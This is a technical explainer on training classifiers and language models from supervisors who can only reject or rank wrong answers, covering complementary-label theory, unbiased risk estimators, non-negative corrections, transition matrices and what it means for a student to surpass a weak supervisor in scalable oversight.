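# Training a model with a supervisor who can only reject or rank wrong answers: can the model surpass the supervisor?

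## What a supervisor who cannot answer can still say, and what surpassing it means

In machine learning, supervision is the information about right and wrong that steers a model's training. The supervisor is the person, model or program whose verdicts serve as the training signal, and the student is the model in training. Most supervision comes from a source that has the answer, as when a person labels a photograph "cat" or a program compares a sum with the stored total. For some tasks, the available people or programs cannot produce the right answer, but they can tell that particular answers are wrong, or that one wrong answer is worse than another. Since at least 2017, researchers have studied how much a model can learn from verdicts like these. A further question is whether the student can surpass the supervisor.

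### Four verdicts on one diagnosis

Suppose a patient has chest pain and a cough, and a student must choose among four diagnoses: heart attack, pneumonia, bronchitis and acid reflux. The correct diagnosis is pneumonia. A supervisor who knows this can give the student an ordinary label, which is one that names the correct answer.

A weaker supervisor may still be able to accept or reject an answer the student proposes, such as acid reflux. Accepting a right answer gives the student as much information as an ordinary label. A rejection marks the answer as wrong without giving the right one, so three candidates remain.

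The supervisor may also rule out an option that nobody proposed. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes a cardiologist who can say that a patient has no cardiovascular disease without knowing what the patient does have. Here she would rule out the heart attack. *Learning from Complementary Labels* (Ishida, Niu and colleagues, 2017) calls this a complementary label, meaning a label that names one class to which the case does not belong. It gives the same information as a rejection, but about an option picked by the supervisor or at random. It may therefore rule out an option the student already rated unlikely, whereas rejecting the student's proposals always addresses mistakes the student actually makes. Yin and colleagues assign each option to one specialist, draw a specialist at random and ask whether that option is the answer.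 A yes yields an ordinary label and a no yields a complementary one.

Finally, the supervisor may rank two wrong answers, for example by judging bronchitis less wrong than acid reflux because it at least puts the illness in the chest. Pairs of wrong answers ranked this way are ranked failures. Ranking requires some standard of closeness to the truth, which the labels right and wrong don't provide on their own. *Varying Shades of Wrong* (Yao, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of finding the shortest path through a network. The shortest path has length 5, and a path of length 8 is less wrong than one of length 11. Anyone who can add up the lengths can rank those two without knowing that 5 is possible. It is harder to see how a supervisor could rank bronchitis above reflux without already suspecting the lungs, so some rankings presuppose a good part of the answer.

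These verdicts convey very different amounts of information. If the four diagnoses start out equally likely, naming the right one supplies log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while a correct rejection supplies log₂ (4/3), about 0.42 bits. With only two options, both verdicts supply the same amount because, as Ishida and colleagues point out, ruling out one option identifies the other. With a million equally likely answers, a rejection eliminates only a millionth of them. The student must get the remaining information from many more verdicts or from what it has already learned elsewhere.

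### Why rejecting may outlast answering

Much of the current interest in such verdicts comes from scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems on tasks where human judgment is unreliable or expensive. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight, while *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defined it as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) uses the older definition, which it reads as a problem of cost. If cost is the obstacle, a rejection is a cheaper substitute for a right answer that somebody could provide, but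 if ability is the obstacle, nobody may be able to provide that answer.

Success would also bring risks as well as benefits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, cautions that methods for overseeing more capable systems can also be used to push capabilities beyond what humans can reliably monitor.

There are three reasons to expect that a supervisor who can no longer answer a question can still reject wrong answers. The first is that producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities, while evaluating one does not, as *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly notes that a solver must construct a chain of deductions from premises to conclusion, while a checker only has to follow it. Rejecting an answer takes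 even less, since finding one faulty step is enough. The second reason is that picking a name from a list can be easier than recalling it, a distinction from cognitive science that *The Future of Facts* (2026) draws on. The third is specialisation. Yin and colleagues argue that experts specialise more narrowly as problems grow harder, so each can rule out possibilities within their own field even though none can settle the whole case.

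Checking an answer is not always much easier than producing one. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) notes that some answers take almost as much effort to check as to produce, and that code can be easy to write but very hard to certify as free of security holes. Even then, a reviewer who finds one hole can reject the code. Checks can also reject correct work. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) deals with language models that list the acceptable answers in advance and silently omit some, so that a check against the list rejects correct answers.

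*Hard2Verify* (2025) measured the asymmetry on open-ended mathematics. Three models checked their own solutions step by step, with human annotations as the reference, and each model consistently judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. This bar is lower than it sounds, because a checker that approved everything would score exactly the share of correct steps. The excess over that share is the number of errors caught minus the number of correct steps wrongly rejected, divided by the total number of steps. A positive excess shows that the checker catches some errors, but not how many it misses.

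### Rejecting every wrong answer, or only some

The number of wrong answers that the supervisor fails to reject determines what a student can learn from its silence. Suppose first that the supervisor rejects every wrong answer and no right one. Then any answer it doesn't reject is correct, and it is a full verifier, a procedure that accepts or rejects finished answers, even if it never explicitly confirms one. Software that checks formal proofs comes close to this. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) treats a sound proof checker as a trust anchor because persuasive writing can't get a faulty proof past it. Such a program may be unable to find any proofs itself. Given the four diagnoses, a supervisor with the same powers would settle the case with at most three rejections. If such a supervisor cannot answer a question, that is only because it cannot search for candidates. Anyone can search a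 short list of options, but with proofs or long programs, the student has to find a candidate that the supervisor doesn't reject.

The cardiologist is a partial rejecter. She objects to the heart attack and has nothing to say about the other three, so the fact that she lets bronchitis through is no evidence for bronchitis. A wrong answer that the supervisor does not reject is an undetected error. Let *p* be the share of the student's proposals that are right and *m* the share of wrong proposals that the supervisor misses, and assume it never rejects a right one. Among the proposals that survive, the share that are right is

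$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m}.$$

If *m* is zero, every surviving answer is right. If the student is right a quarter of the time and the supervisor misses a fifth of the errors, about 63% of surviving answers are right. If the same supervisor judges problems that the student gets right only once in a hundred tries, the figure drops to about 5%. So a miss rate that looks harmless on easy problems can ruin the signal on hard ones, where a student would have to do better than its supervisor.

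### The training terms

A classifier is a function *f* that assigns each input *x* to one of *K* classes. A loss is a number that measures how bad a prediction is, and the risk is the expected loss over all the cases the classifier might meet:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}(f(x), y)\right].$$

With a loss of 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, the risk is the error rate. We train a classifier to have low average loss on the examples, hoping that its risk will be low too. The formula contains *y*, the correct class, which a rejecting supervisor does not provide. The theory of complementary labels starts with how to estimate the risk without *y*.

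Given a question *x*, a language model assigns a probability π(*y*|*x*) to every possible text *y*, building it up one word fragment at a time, and answers by sampling from this distribution. At a low "temperature" setting, the samples concentrate on the most probable answers. Because the probabilities sum to one, lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. Which others depends on the model and the training method, not on the rejection alone.

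Supervised fine-tuning further trains a model that has already learned from a large body of text, making a set of supplied answers more probable. The model learns to imitate these answers, so they normally need to be good.

In reinforcement learning, the student instead produces its own answers, and training adjusts it to maximise their expected reward. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the now dominant variety for reasoning tasks, in which an objective check, such as a set of unit tests, supplies the reward. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the reward as 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Broadly, training then makes correct answers more likely and incorrect ones less likely. In mathematics, the check usually compares the student's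 answer with a stored solution. This kind of checker only accepts or rejects, but it contains the answer, so it should not count as a supervisor who cannot solve the task. Unit tests are a better example, because people can often write tests for a program they could not write themselves.

Preference tuning works from pairs. Each pair has a chosen response and a rejected one, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains it, developers first fit a reward function to people's comparisons and then train the model against that function. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups together the methods that skip the reward function and learn from the pairs directly. The best known is direct preference optimisation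 (DPO), which Yao and colleagues use for ranked failures. For a chosen answer *a*₊ and a rejected answer *a*₋ its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a_+|x)}{\pi_0(a_+|x)} - \log\frac{\pi(a_-|x)}{\pi_0(a_-|x)}\right]\right),$$

where π₀ is a frozen reference model, usually the student as it was before tuning, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the tuning holds the student to that reference. Only the difference in the square brackets matters. The loss can fall while both answers become less probable, and nothing in it requires the chosen answer to be right.

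The last term is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a student solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^k. In practice *p* is unknown, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) warns that plugging an estimated success rate into this formula gives results that are too low. The usual remedy is to draw *n* ≥ *k* samples, count the *c* correct ones and compute

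$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

which is one minus the chance that *k* samples picked from the *n* are all failures.

### Four senses of "past the supervisor"

Showing that a student has surpassed its supervisor requires someone who knows the right answers. Experimenters therefore usually pick tasks with known solutions, hide the solutions from the supervisor and use them only for scoring. Bowman and colleagues develop one such design, "sandwiching", from a proposal by Cotra. Non-experts supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts join only at the end, to judge the outcome. Even when the solutions are known, "better than the supervisor" can mean at least four things.

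*(a) Better than the supervisor answering alone.* Student and supervisor take the same test, and the student scores higher. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, built their experiments around this comparison: a small model labels examples, a large model trains on those labels, and the question is how far the large model rises above the small one. They express the rise as the performance gap recovered,

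$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}},$$

where the ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on ordinary labels. A supervisor at 60%, a student at 70% and a ceiling at 80% would give one half. When the supervisor cannot answer at all, the bar is very low, and the student may have cleared it before training began. A claim in this sense means little without the student's starting score.

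*(b) The student is more accurate than the supervisor's verdicts.* This sense compares the student with the training signal itself. If a tenth of the verdicts are wrong, the trained student must be wrong on less than a tenth of the same answers when it judges them. In the set-up of Burns and colleagues, the verdicts are the supervisor's own answers, so this comparison is the same as the one in sense (a). For a supervisor who only rejects, the two can differ. The cardiologist may be very poor at naming the illness but almost never wrong when she excludes a heart attack, so a student could easily beat her at diagnosis but have little room to beat her at exclusion. The two scores also have different baselines. With four options, random guessing is right three times in four at ruling one out but only once in four at naming the correct one, so a student's accuracy at naming should never be compared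 directly with a supervisor's accuracy at rejecting.

*(c) The student's answer is better than the best answer in the training data.* A student trained only on paths of length 8 and 11 would meet this standard by finding the path of length 5. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines a similar standard for models that imitate a group of experts: the model transcends them if its average reward exceeds that of the best single expert. That standard is easier to meet than (c), which compares answers rather than averages. A model can earn a higher average reward than every expert by cancelling out their individual errors, even though each good answer it gives was already somewhere in the data. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three routes. The first two, averaging out errors and following the right specialist on each question, work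 only if some expert supplied the right answer. Only the third, combining facts from different experts to answer a question that none of them could, yields answers that no source contained. Training only on wrong answers tests (c) cleanly, because any right answer to a training question is then better than every answer the student saw for that question.

*(d) Able to do what the untrained student could not do even with many samples.* "Untrained" means before the training in question. Yue and colleagues made this comparison a standard test. If the earlier model also solves a problem at least once in a few hundred attempts, training has made an existing ability more reliable rather than adding a new one. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) counts newly solved problems, meaning those for which none of 256 samples was correct before training and at least one is correct afterwards. Such gains are plausibly hard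 to achieve with reinforcement learning because, as *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) observes, a problem on which no sample succeeds gives training no success to reinforce.

Any such test depends on the number of samples. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, calculates that a student with a 1% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 256 attempts with probability 0.92, and one with a 0.01% chance with probability only 0.025. A problem that the student solves once in a thousand attempts will look unsolvable in about 77% of such trials. Yue and colleagues concede that an astronomical number of random strings would contain every correct solution, and in mathematics a student can reach the right final answer by faulty reasoning. "Could not do" therefore always means "could not do in a given number of attempts", and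 researchers still dispute what the published pass@k curves establish. Sense (d) does not apply to multiple-choice questions, because blind guessing among four diagnoses finds the right one within sixteen tries 99% of the time. An experiment on such questions can at best show surpassing in one of the other three senses.

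## Learning a classifier from labels that say what an example is not

In 2017, Ishida and colleagues proved that complementary labels alone are enough to estimate a classifier's risk, provided the supervisor picks at random which wrong class to rule out. Most later work on complementary labels either extends this result or addresses the practical problems with applying it.

### A random exclusion

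Write *ȳ* for the excluded class. The assumption is that each of the *K* − 1 wrong classes has the same chance of being *ȳ*, whatever the example looks like:

$$P(\bar y=k\mid y,x)=\begin{cases}1/(K-1)&\text{if }k\neq y,\\0&\text{if }k=y.\end{cases}$$

Below, *p* stands for the distribution of examples with their true classes, and *p̄* for the distribution of examples with their complementary labels.

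A program can collect such data by asking an annotator about one randomly chosen class per example and keeping only the "no" answers. With *K* classes, every example has the same (*K* − 1)/*K* chance of getting a "no", so discarding the "yes" answers doesn't change the mix of examples. However, in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*, Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) call the uniform assumption too strong because real annotations tend to be imbalanced and biased.

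### From exclusions to the error rate

The simplest case of the theorem concerns the plain error rate. Suppose a classifier answers bronchitis when the patient has pneumonia. The random exclusion lands on bronchitis with probability 1/(*K* − 1). If the classifier is right, the exclusion never lands on its answer. So the supervisor's exclusions hit a fixed fraction of the classifier's mistakes and nothing else, which gives

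$$\text{error rate}=(K-1)\cdot P\big(f(x)=\bar y\big).$$

If a four-class classifier chooses the excluded class 10% of the time, it is wrong 30% of the time. Experimenters can use this relationship to estimate accuracy without any true labels.

The error rate is no use for training by small adjustments, because it changes in jumps. Training needs a loss that varies smoothly with the scores that the classifier gives to the classes, and Ishida and colleagues asked which smooth losses allow the same trick. Let 𝓛(*f*(*x*), *k*) be the ordinary loss if class *k* is correct, and let 𝓛̄(*f*(*x*), *k*) be a second, "complementary" loss that applies if the supervisor excludes class *k*. The theorem requires two constants, *M*₁ and *M*₂, such that for every example and every class

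$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}\bar{\mathcal L}(f(x),j)=M_1,\qquad \bar{\mathcal L}(f(x),k)+\mathcal L(f(x),k)=M_2.$$

The second condition makes the two losses opposites. The more a classifier favours a class, the less it pays if that class is right and the more it pays if that class is excluded. The proof then takes three steps:

$$\begin{aligned}(K-1)\,\mathbb E_{\bar p}\big[\bar{\mathcal L}(f(x),\bar y)\big]&=\mathbb E_{p}\Big[\sum_{j\neq y}\bar{\mathcal L}(f(x),j)\Big]\\&=\mathbb E_{p}\big[M_1-\bar{\mathcal L}(f(x),y)\big]\\&=M_1-M_2+\mathbb E_{p}\big[\mathcal L(f(x),y)\big].\end{aligned}$$

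The first line uses the uniform assumption, under which the factor *K* − 1 cancels. The second uses the first condition to trade a sum over all the wrong classes for a single term in the right one, and the third uses the second condition to turn that term into the ordinary loss. The last expectation is the risk, so

$$R(f)=(K-1)\,\mathbb E_{\bar p}\big[\bar{\mathcal L}(f(x),\bar y)\big]-M_1+M_2.$$

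The right-hand side contains no *y*. Averaging it over a sample of complementary labels gives an unbiased estimate, meaning it is correct on average over all possible samples.

Losses that meet the conditions can be built from any function ℓ with ℓ(*z*) + ℓ(−*z*) = 1, such as the sigmoid loss 1/(1 + e^*z*). One construction compares the classes in pairs. If *g*ₖ is the score of class *k*, the ordinary loss adds up ℓ(*g*ᵧ − *g*ⱼ) over all wrong classes *j*, and the complementary loss adds up ℓ(*g*ⱼ − *g*ₖ) over all classes *j* other than the excluded class *k*. Each pair of classes then adds 1 to the sum in the first condition, so *M*₁ = *K*(*K* − 1)/2, and *M*₂ = *K* − 1. These losses are non-convex, which makes them harder to minimise, and they do not include cross-entropy, the most popular loss in deep learning.

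### Learning the right class from its absence

The theorem makes training consistent: as the number of complementary labels grows, the trained classifier approaches the best one that its model family contains. This may seem odd, since nobody ever gave a correct label. But picture a large group of patients who present alike and all have pneumonia. About a third of the exclusions fall on heart attack, a third on bronchitis and a third on acid reflux, while none fall on pneumonia. Each label leaves three candidates, and the group as a whole leaves one. If patients who look alike don't all have the same illness, the rule is

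$$P(\bar y=k\mid x)=\frac{1-P(y=k\mid x)}{K-1},$$

so the most probable class is the one that the supervisor excludes least often. Lin and Lin (2022), in *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, turn this into a method of its own. They train a model to predict which class the supervisor will exclude. With uniform exclusions, the method then answers with the class that the model considers least likely to be excluded.

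How much data this takes depends heavily on *K*. For a version of the loss that scores each class against all the rest, Ishida and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

$$R(\hat f)-R(f^*)\le 4K(K-1)\,L_\ell\,\mathfrak R_n+(K-1)\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here *f̂* is the trained classifier, *f*\* is the best classifier in the family, *n* is the number of complementary labels and *L*ℓ is the steepest slope of ℓ. The Rademacher complexity, ℜₙ, measures how well the family can fit noise on *n* examples. For linear models of bounded size it shrinks like 1/√*n*, so the whole bound does too, which is the best possible rate without strong extra assumptions. Adding classes increases the constants but doesn't change the rate. Going from 3 classes to 10 multiplies the first term by 15 and the second by 4.5. Offsetting this takes 225 times as much data for the first term and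 about 20 times as much for the second. These figures come from a worst-case bound, so a real student may need far less data.

In 2017, Ishida and colleagues found that accuracy fell steeply as the number of digits grew. They trained a linear model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using 500 examples per class, each labeled only with one randomly chosen digit that it was not. Accuracy was about 95% with three digits, 88% with five and 57% with all ten, where guessing would give 10%. Ye, Mai and colleagues (2024) reported about 94% on all ten digits in their *libcll* benchmark, using a small neural network and again one uniformly random exclusion per example. Much of the gain probably comes from more data, since the full MNIST training set has 60,000 images and the 2017 experiment used 5,000.

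Exclusions also turned out to be worth less than a simple count suggests. It takes *K* − 1 exclusions to identify the class of one example, so Ishida and colleagues compared a small set of ordinary labels with *K* − 1 times as many complementary ones. With three classes, the two did about equally well. On a set of pen-written digits with ten classes, 72 ordinary labels per class gave 62% accuracy, 647 complementary labels per class gave 41%, and training on both sets together gave 67%. The lower accuracy from complementary labels makes sense because, if the ten classes start out equally likely, nine exclusions spread over nine different examples carry at most about 1.4 bits in total, while one ordinary label carries 3.3.

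Accuracy keeps falling as the number of classes grows, even for the best recent methods. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (Mai, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on small photographs with uniform exclusions. The best accuracy was about 65% with 10 classes, 21% with 20, 6% with 100 and 4% with 200, although deliberately non-uniform exclusions do far better. The signal becomes faint with many classes. CIFAR-100, the 100-class set, has 500 training images per class, so across the 500 pictures of a given animal, the supervisor excludes each wrong class about five times and the right class never. The student has to identify the right class from about five missing exclusions, scattered over 500 different photographs. In CIFAR-10, the ten-class set, about 556 are missing.

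### Any loss, and a worked example

Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, removed the conditions on the loss. Their proof starts from the rule for *P*(*ȳ* = *k* | *x*) above and solves it for the probability of the true class:

$$P(y=k\mid x)=1-(K-1)\,P(\bar y=k\mid x).$$

Let ℓ(*k*, *x*) be the loss that the classifier would incur on *x* if *k* were correct. The risk is the average of these losses, weighted by the probabilities on the left. Putting the right-hand side in their place gives

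$$R(f)=\mathbb E_{\bar p}\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell(k,x)-(K-1)\,\ell(\bar y,x)\Big].$$

The formula adds up the loss for each class as if it were the correct one, then subtracts *K* − 1 times the loss for the excluded class. The 2017 formula is a special case.

Take the patient with pneumonia again, and a classifier that gives heart attack a probability of 0.1, pneumonia 0.6, bronchitis 0.2 and acid reflux 0.1. With cross-entropy, the loss for a class is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so the four losses are 2.303, 0.511, 1.609 and 2.303, and they add up to 6.73. The true loss is the one for pneumonia, 0.511, but the student never sees it. What it sees depends on the draw:

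| Excluded diagnosis | Estimated loss |
|---|---|
| Heart attack | 6.73 − 3 × 2.303 = −0.18 |
| Bronchitis | 6.73 − 3 × 1.609 = 1.90 |
| Acid reflux | 6.73 − 3 × 2.303 = −0.18 |

The three estimates average 0.51, as the theorem requires, but none is close to 0.51. Two are negative, although a cross-entropy loss cannot be negative.

### When the estimated risk falls below zero

Negative values do harm in training because they don't average out when the student receives only one exclusion per example and trains on it repeatedly. Suppose this patient's label is "not a heart attack". The classifier can lower its estimated loss by pushing the probability of a heart attack towards zero. At 0.001, with the rest split evenly among the other three classes, the estimated loss is −10.5, but the true loss has risen from 0.51 to 1.10 because the classifier no longer prefers pneumonia. The estimated loss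 has no lower bound, so a flexible model can keep lowering it by memorising which class each training example's label excludes.

This happened on MNIST when Ishida and colleagues trained a linear model with cross-entropy. The estimated risk dropped below zero after about 100 passes through the data, and test accuracy peaked at about the same point and then declined. With a neural network, which can memorise more, the estimate went negative much sooner and accuracy fell further. The pairwise loss of 2017 has a milder form of the same weakness. It is bounded, so its estimate can't fall without limit, but with ten classes the constants *M*₂ − *M*₁ still allow it to reach −36.

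Their remedy splits the estimate into one term per class. For *n* examples, the term for class *k* is

$$r_k=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(k,x_i)-\frac{K-1}{n}\sum_{i:\,\bar y_i=k}\ell(k,x_i).$$

Each *r*ₖ estimates how much the examples that truly belong to class *k* contribute to the risk. That contribution can't be negative, so the non-negative correction replaces each *r*ₖ with max(0, *r*ₖ). A harsher variant reverses the training step whenever a term goes negative on a batch of data, which undoes some of the memorising. Both corrections bias the estimate. In tests with flexible models, the uncorrected estimate did worst, and the harsher variant did best for most of the training. Wang and colleagues still used a correction of this type in 2026.

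### Unbiased, but pointing the wrong way

The correction treats a symptom, so Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, looked for the cause by training two models with the same unbiased loss. One model kept the same excluded class for each example throughout training, while the other got a newly drawn one on every pass. Only the first model's estimated risk went deeply negative and stayed there, which locates the problem in the single fixed exclusion. Redrawing is not a practical solution, because over 300 passes it reveals practically every wrong class for every example, which amounts to revealing the true label.

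Training follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes reduce the loss fastest. If the estimate of the risk is unbiased, its gradient is unbiased too, but that again holds only on average. For the pneumonia patient, one can work out how a small training step would change the four scores, up to a common factor:

| Source of the step | Heart attack | Pneumonia | Bronchitis | Acid reflux |
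|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | −0.10 | +0.40 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Heart attack excluded, unbiased loss | −2.10 | +0.40 | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Heart attack excluded, loss −ln(1 − *p*) | −0.10 | +0.07 | +0.02 | +0.01 |

The unbiased loss gives a step about five times too long, and it raises both remaining wrong diagnoses more than the right one. Steps for the other two exclusions would cancel these errors, but the supervisor ruled out only one diagnosis.

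The last row shows the alternative Chou and colleagues recommend. They start from the exact identity for the error rate, under which a classifier should avoid naming the excluded class, and only then replace the all-or-nothing count with a smooth loss. One choice is −ln(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the excluded class. This loss can't go negative. Its gradient is biased, but only mildly in this example. Averaged over the three possible exclusions, the step points in almost exactly the right direction but is about a quarter of the correct length. In measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the unbiased gradient had a mean squared error roughly 250 times that of this one. The new losses also gave higher accuracy. With one type of network on CIFAR-10, they reached 54 to 55%, compared with 29% for the unbiased loss, 34% for the non-negative correction, and 41% for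 the backward-stepping variant.

The loss −ln(1 − *p*) also raises the remaining classes in proportion to the probabilities they already have. This helps here because the classifier already favours pneumonia. If it had favoured bronchitis, the same exclusion would have strengthened bronchitis most, and only exclusions of bronchitis for similar patients could have corrected the classifier.

### Ruling out several classes at once

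A supervisor may be able to exclude more than one class. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels*, by Feng, Kaneko and colleagues (2020), extends the theorem to this case. A program first draws a size *s*, then a random set of *s* classes, and asks whether the right class is among them. The sets that draw a "no" become the labels. If *Ȳ* is such a set, the unbiased loss is

$$\sum_{k\notin\bar Y}\ell(k,x)-\frac{K-1-s}{s}\sum_{k\in\bar Y}\ell(k,x).$$

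With *s* = 1 this is the 2019 formula. With *s* = *K* − 1 the second part is zero, which correctly leaves only the ordinary loss for the one remaining class. For the pneumonia patient and *s* = 2, excluding heart attack and reflux gives −0.18, and excluding either of the other two pairs gives 0.86. The average is still 0.51, but the estimates span about half the range they did with single exclusions. The error bound of Feng and colleagues also shrinks as the sets of excluded classes grow.

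One could also split each set into single exclusions and use the older methods, but this loses information. If a supervisor rules out eight of ten classes, the right answer is one of the remaining two. After splitting, each of the eight labels rules out only one class, and a method that treats them as unrelated never combines them. The experiments support this, though the choice of loss matters at least as much. On CIFAR-10, with random sets that mostly covered around half the classes, a network reached about 76% accuracy when trained to minimise the negative logarithm of the total probability outside the excluded set. The unbiased loss with cross-entropy reached 45% on the same sets. For a single exclusion, the better loss is −ln(1 − *p*), so the two papers of 2020 reached the same solution. *Risk-Consistent Multiclass Learning from Random Label-Subset Membership Queries* (2026) also uses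 the "yes" answers, combining both kinds of reply in one estimate.

### Answers that no verdict contained

Every label in these training sets names a wrong class for its example, so a classifier that names the right digit 94% of the time gives better answers than any it was shown. It therefore surpasses its supervisor in sense (c). One exclusion isn't enough to identify a digit, but the classifier can combine thousands of them from similar-looking digits, provided it treats similar inputs alike. *Intra-Cluster Mixup* (Mai and Lin, 2025) makes this pooling explicit. It groups images using a network that learned visual similarity without labels, then blends pairs of images from the same group along with their exclusions. On MNIST, blending arbitrary pairs often excludes the true class of one of the two images, with a noise rate of 16%. Blending within groups lowers the rate to about 1% and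 raises accuracy by 13 to 20 points compared with arbitrary pairs.

The experiments don't show a student beating its supervisor in senses (a) or (b). In the uniform benchmarks, programs that had the true labels chose a wrong class at random to exclude. These exclusions are never wrong, so the student can't be more accurate than they are. A human who could judge every class correctly would be a full verifier, and could find the right class by checking the short list of options. When Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023) collected exclusions from people in *CLImage*, accuracy dropped notably, mostly because annotators sometimes excluded the true class. In the later comparison by Mai and colleagues, one standard method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 65% with simulated exclusions to 39% with human ones.

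The theorem leaves room for a stronger result because it doesn't restrict who gives each verdict. The exclusions could come from many people who each know a single class, as long as together they cover all the classes evenly. A student trained on their verdicts could then name answers that none of them could name alone. But a cardiologist working alone can only exclude heart attack, so her exclusions can't teach the student to tell pneumonia from bronchitis, no matter how many patients she sees.

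## When exclusions determine the right answer

The results so far assume a supervisor who is equally likely to exclude any of the wrong classes. Real supervisors exclude some classes more often than others, and their choice may depend on what the right class is. Under some of these patterns, enough data still determines the right answer, which can even be easier to learn than under random exclusions. Under others, no amount of data determines it.

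### A supervisor's habits as a table

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Biased Complementary Labels*, describe these habits with a transition matrix. This is a table *Q* with a row for each true class and a column for each excluded class. Its entries are the probabilities

$$Q_{jk}=P(\bar y=k\mid y=j).$$

Each row adds up to 1, and the diagonal is zero if the supervisor never excludes the right class. With uniform exclusions, every off-diagonal entry is 1/(*K* − 1). The table also depends on the assumption that only the true class affects which class the supervisor excludes, so a blurry photograph of a cat has the same exclusion probabilities as a sharp one.

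To find how often the supervisor excludes class *k* for examples that look like *x*, add up over the classes they might belong to:

$$P(\bar y=k\mid x)=\sum_{j}Q_{jk}\,P(y=j\mid x).$$

Suppose that among patients who look alike, 60% have diagnosis A, 30% have B and 10% have C. With uniform exclusions, the supervisor says "not A" for half of the patients with B and half of those with C, which is (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2 of all these patients. The same calculation gives 0.35 for "not B" and 0.45 for "not C". The student can recover the original shares from these three frequencies alone. The share of A is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, and the same formula gives 0.3 for B and 0.1 for C.

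Now take a supervisor who says "not C" for every patient with A or B, and who picks "not A" or "not B" at random for patients with C:

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&1\\ \tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the same patients, 90% of the exclusions are "not C", 5% are "not A" and 5% are "not B". A group with 30% A and 60% B would produce the same frequencies, as would a group with 90% A and no B. The student can learn that 90% of patients have A or B, but it cannot learn which, however much data it gets, even though every exclusion is correct.

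### What it takes to recover the answer

Yu and colleagues prove that exclusions are enough to determine the right answer if *Q* has an inverse and the student knows *Q*. The student predicts a probability for each class and uses *Q* to convert these into predicted exclusion frequencies. Training adjusts the class probabilities to make the predicted frequencies match the supervisor's actual exclusions. With unlimited data and a suitable loss, such as cross-entropy, the match becomes exact. Because *Q* has an inverse, only one set of class probabilities could produce those frequencies. The matrix above has no inverse because two of its rows are the same.

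If examples can come in any mix of classes, an inverse is also necessary. Without one, some shift of probability between the classes leaves every exclusion frequency unchanged. When the leading classes are almost tied, that shift changes which class is most probable, so the student can't even be sure which single answer is best.

Many tasks don't contain such mixes. A handwritten 7 is nearly always clearly a 7. Wang, Ning and Roth (2020), in *Learnability with Indirect Supervision Signals*, study the case where each example has one definite class and the student's model family contains the correct classifier. If the student knows *Q*, it can then learn the right answers as long as no two rows are the same. Consider a supervisor who says "not C" when a patient has illness A, "not A" when the illness is C, and either of the two with equal probability when it is B. This supervisor never excludes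 B, so *Q* has a column of zeros and no inverse. But if patients who look alike all have the same illness, the student can still tell which it is. The illness is A if the exclusions are all "not C", C if they are all "not A", and B if they are an even mixture. The method fails when half the patients in a group have A and half have C, because their exclusions look just like those for B.

This example also contradicts a claim by Yu and colleagues that a student cannot learn a class the supervisor never excludes. Their method might fail here, since it predicts probabilities and cannot choose between "all B" and "half A, half C". A student that has to commit to one class per example would succeed. The same reasoning can explain why they got 98.6% accuracy on the MNIST digits with a non-invertible matrix, the same as with an invertible one. The rows of the non-invertible matrix all differ, and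 few digits are truly ambiguous.

Wang, Ning and Roth call their condition separation, and it also covers a student who knows *Q* only in part. Let 𝒟ᵢ(*x*) be the set of all rows that class *i* might have for example *x*, given what the student knows. Separation requires

$$\gamma=\inf_{x,\;i\neq j}\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal D_i(x)\,\|\,\mathcal D_j(x)\big)>0,$$

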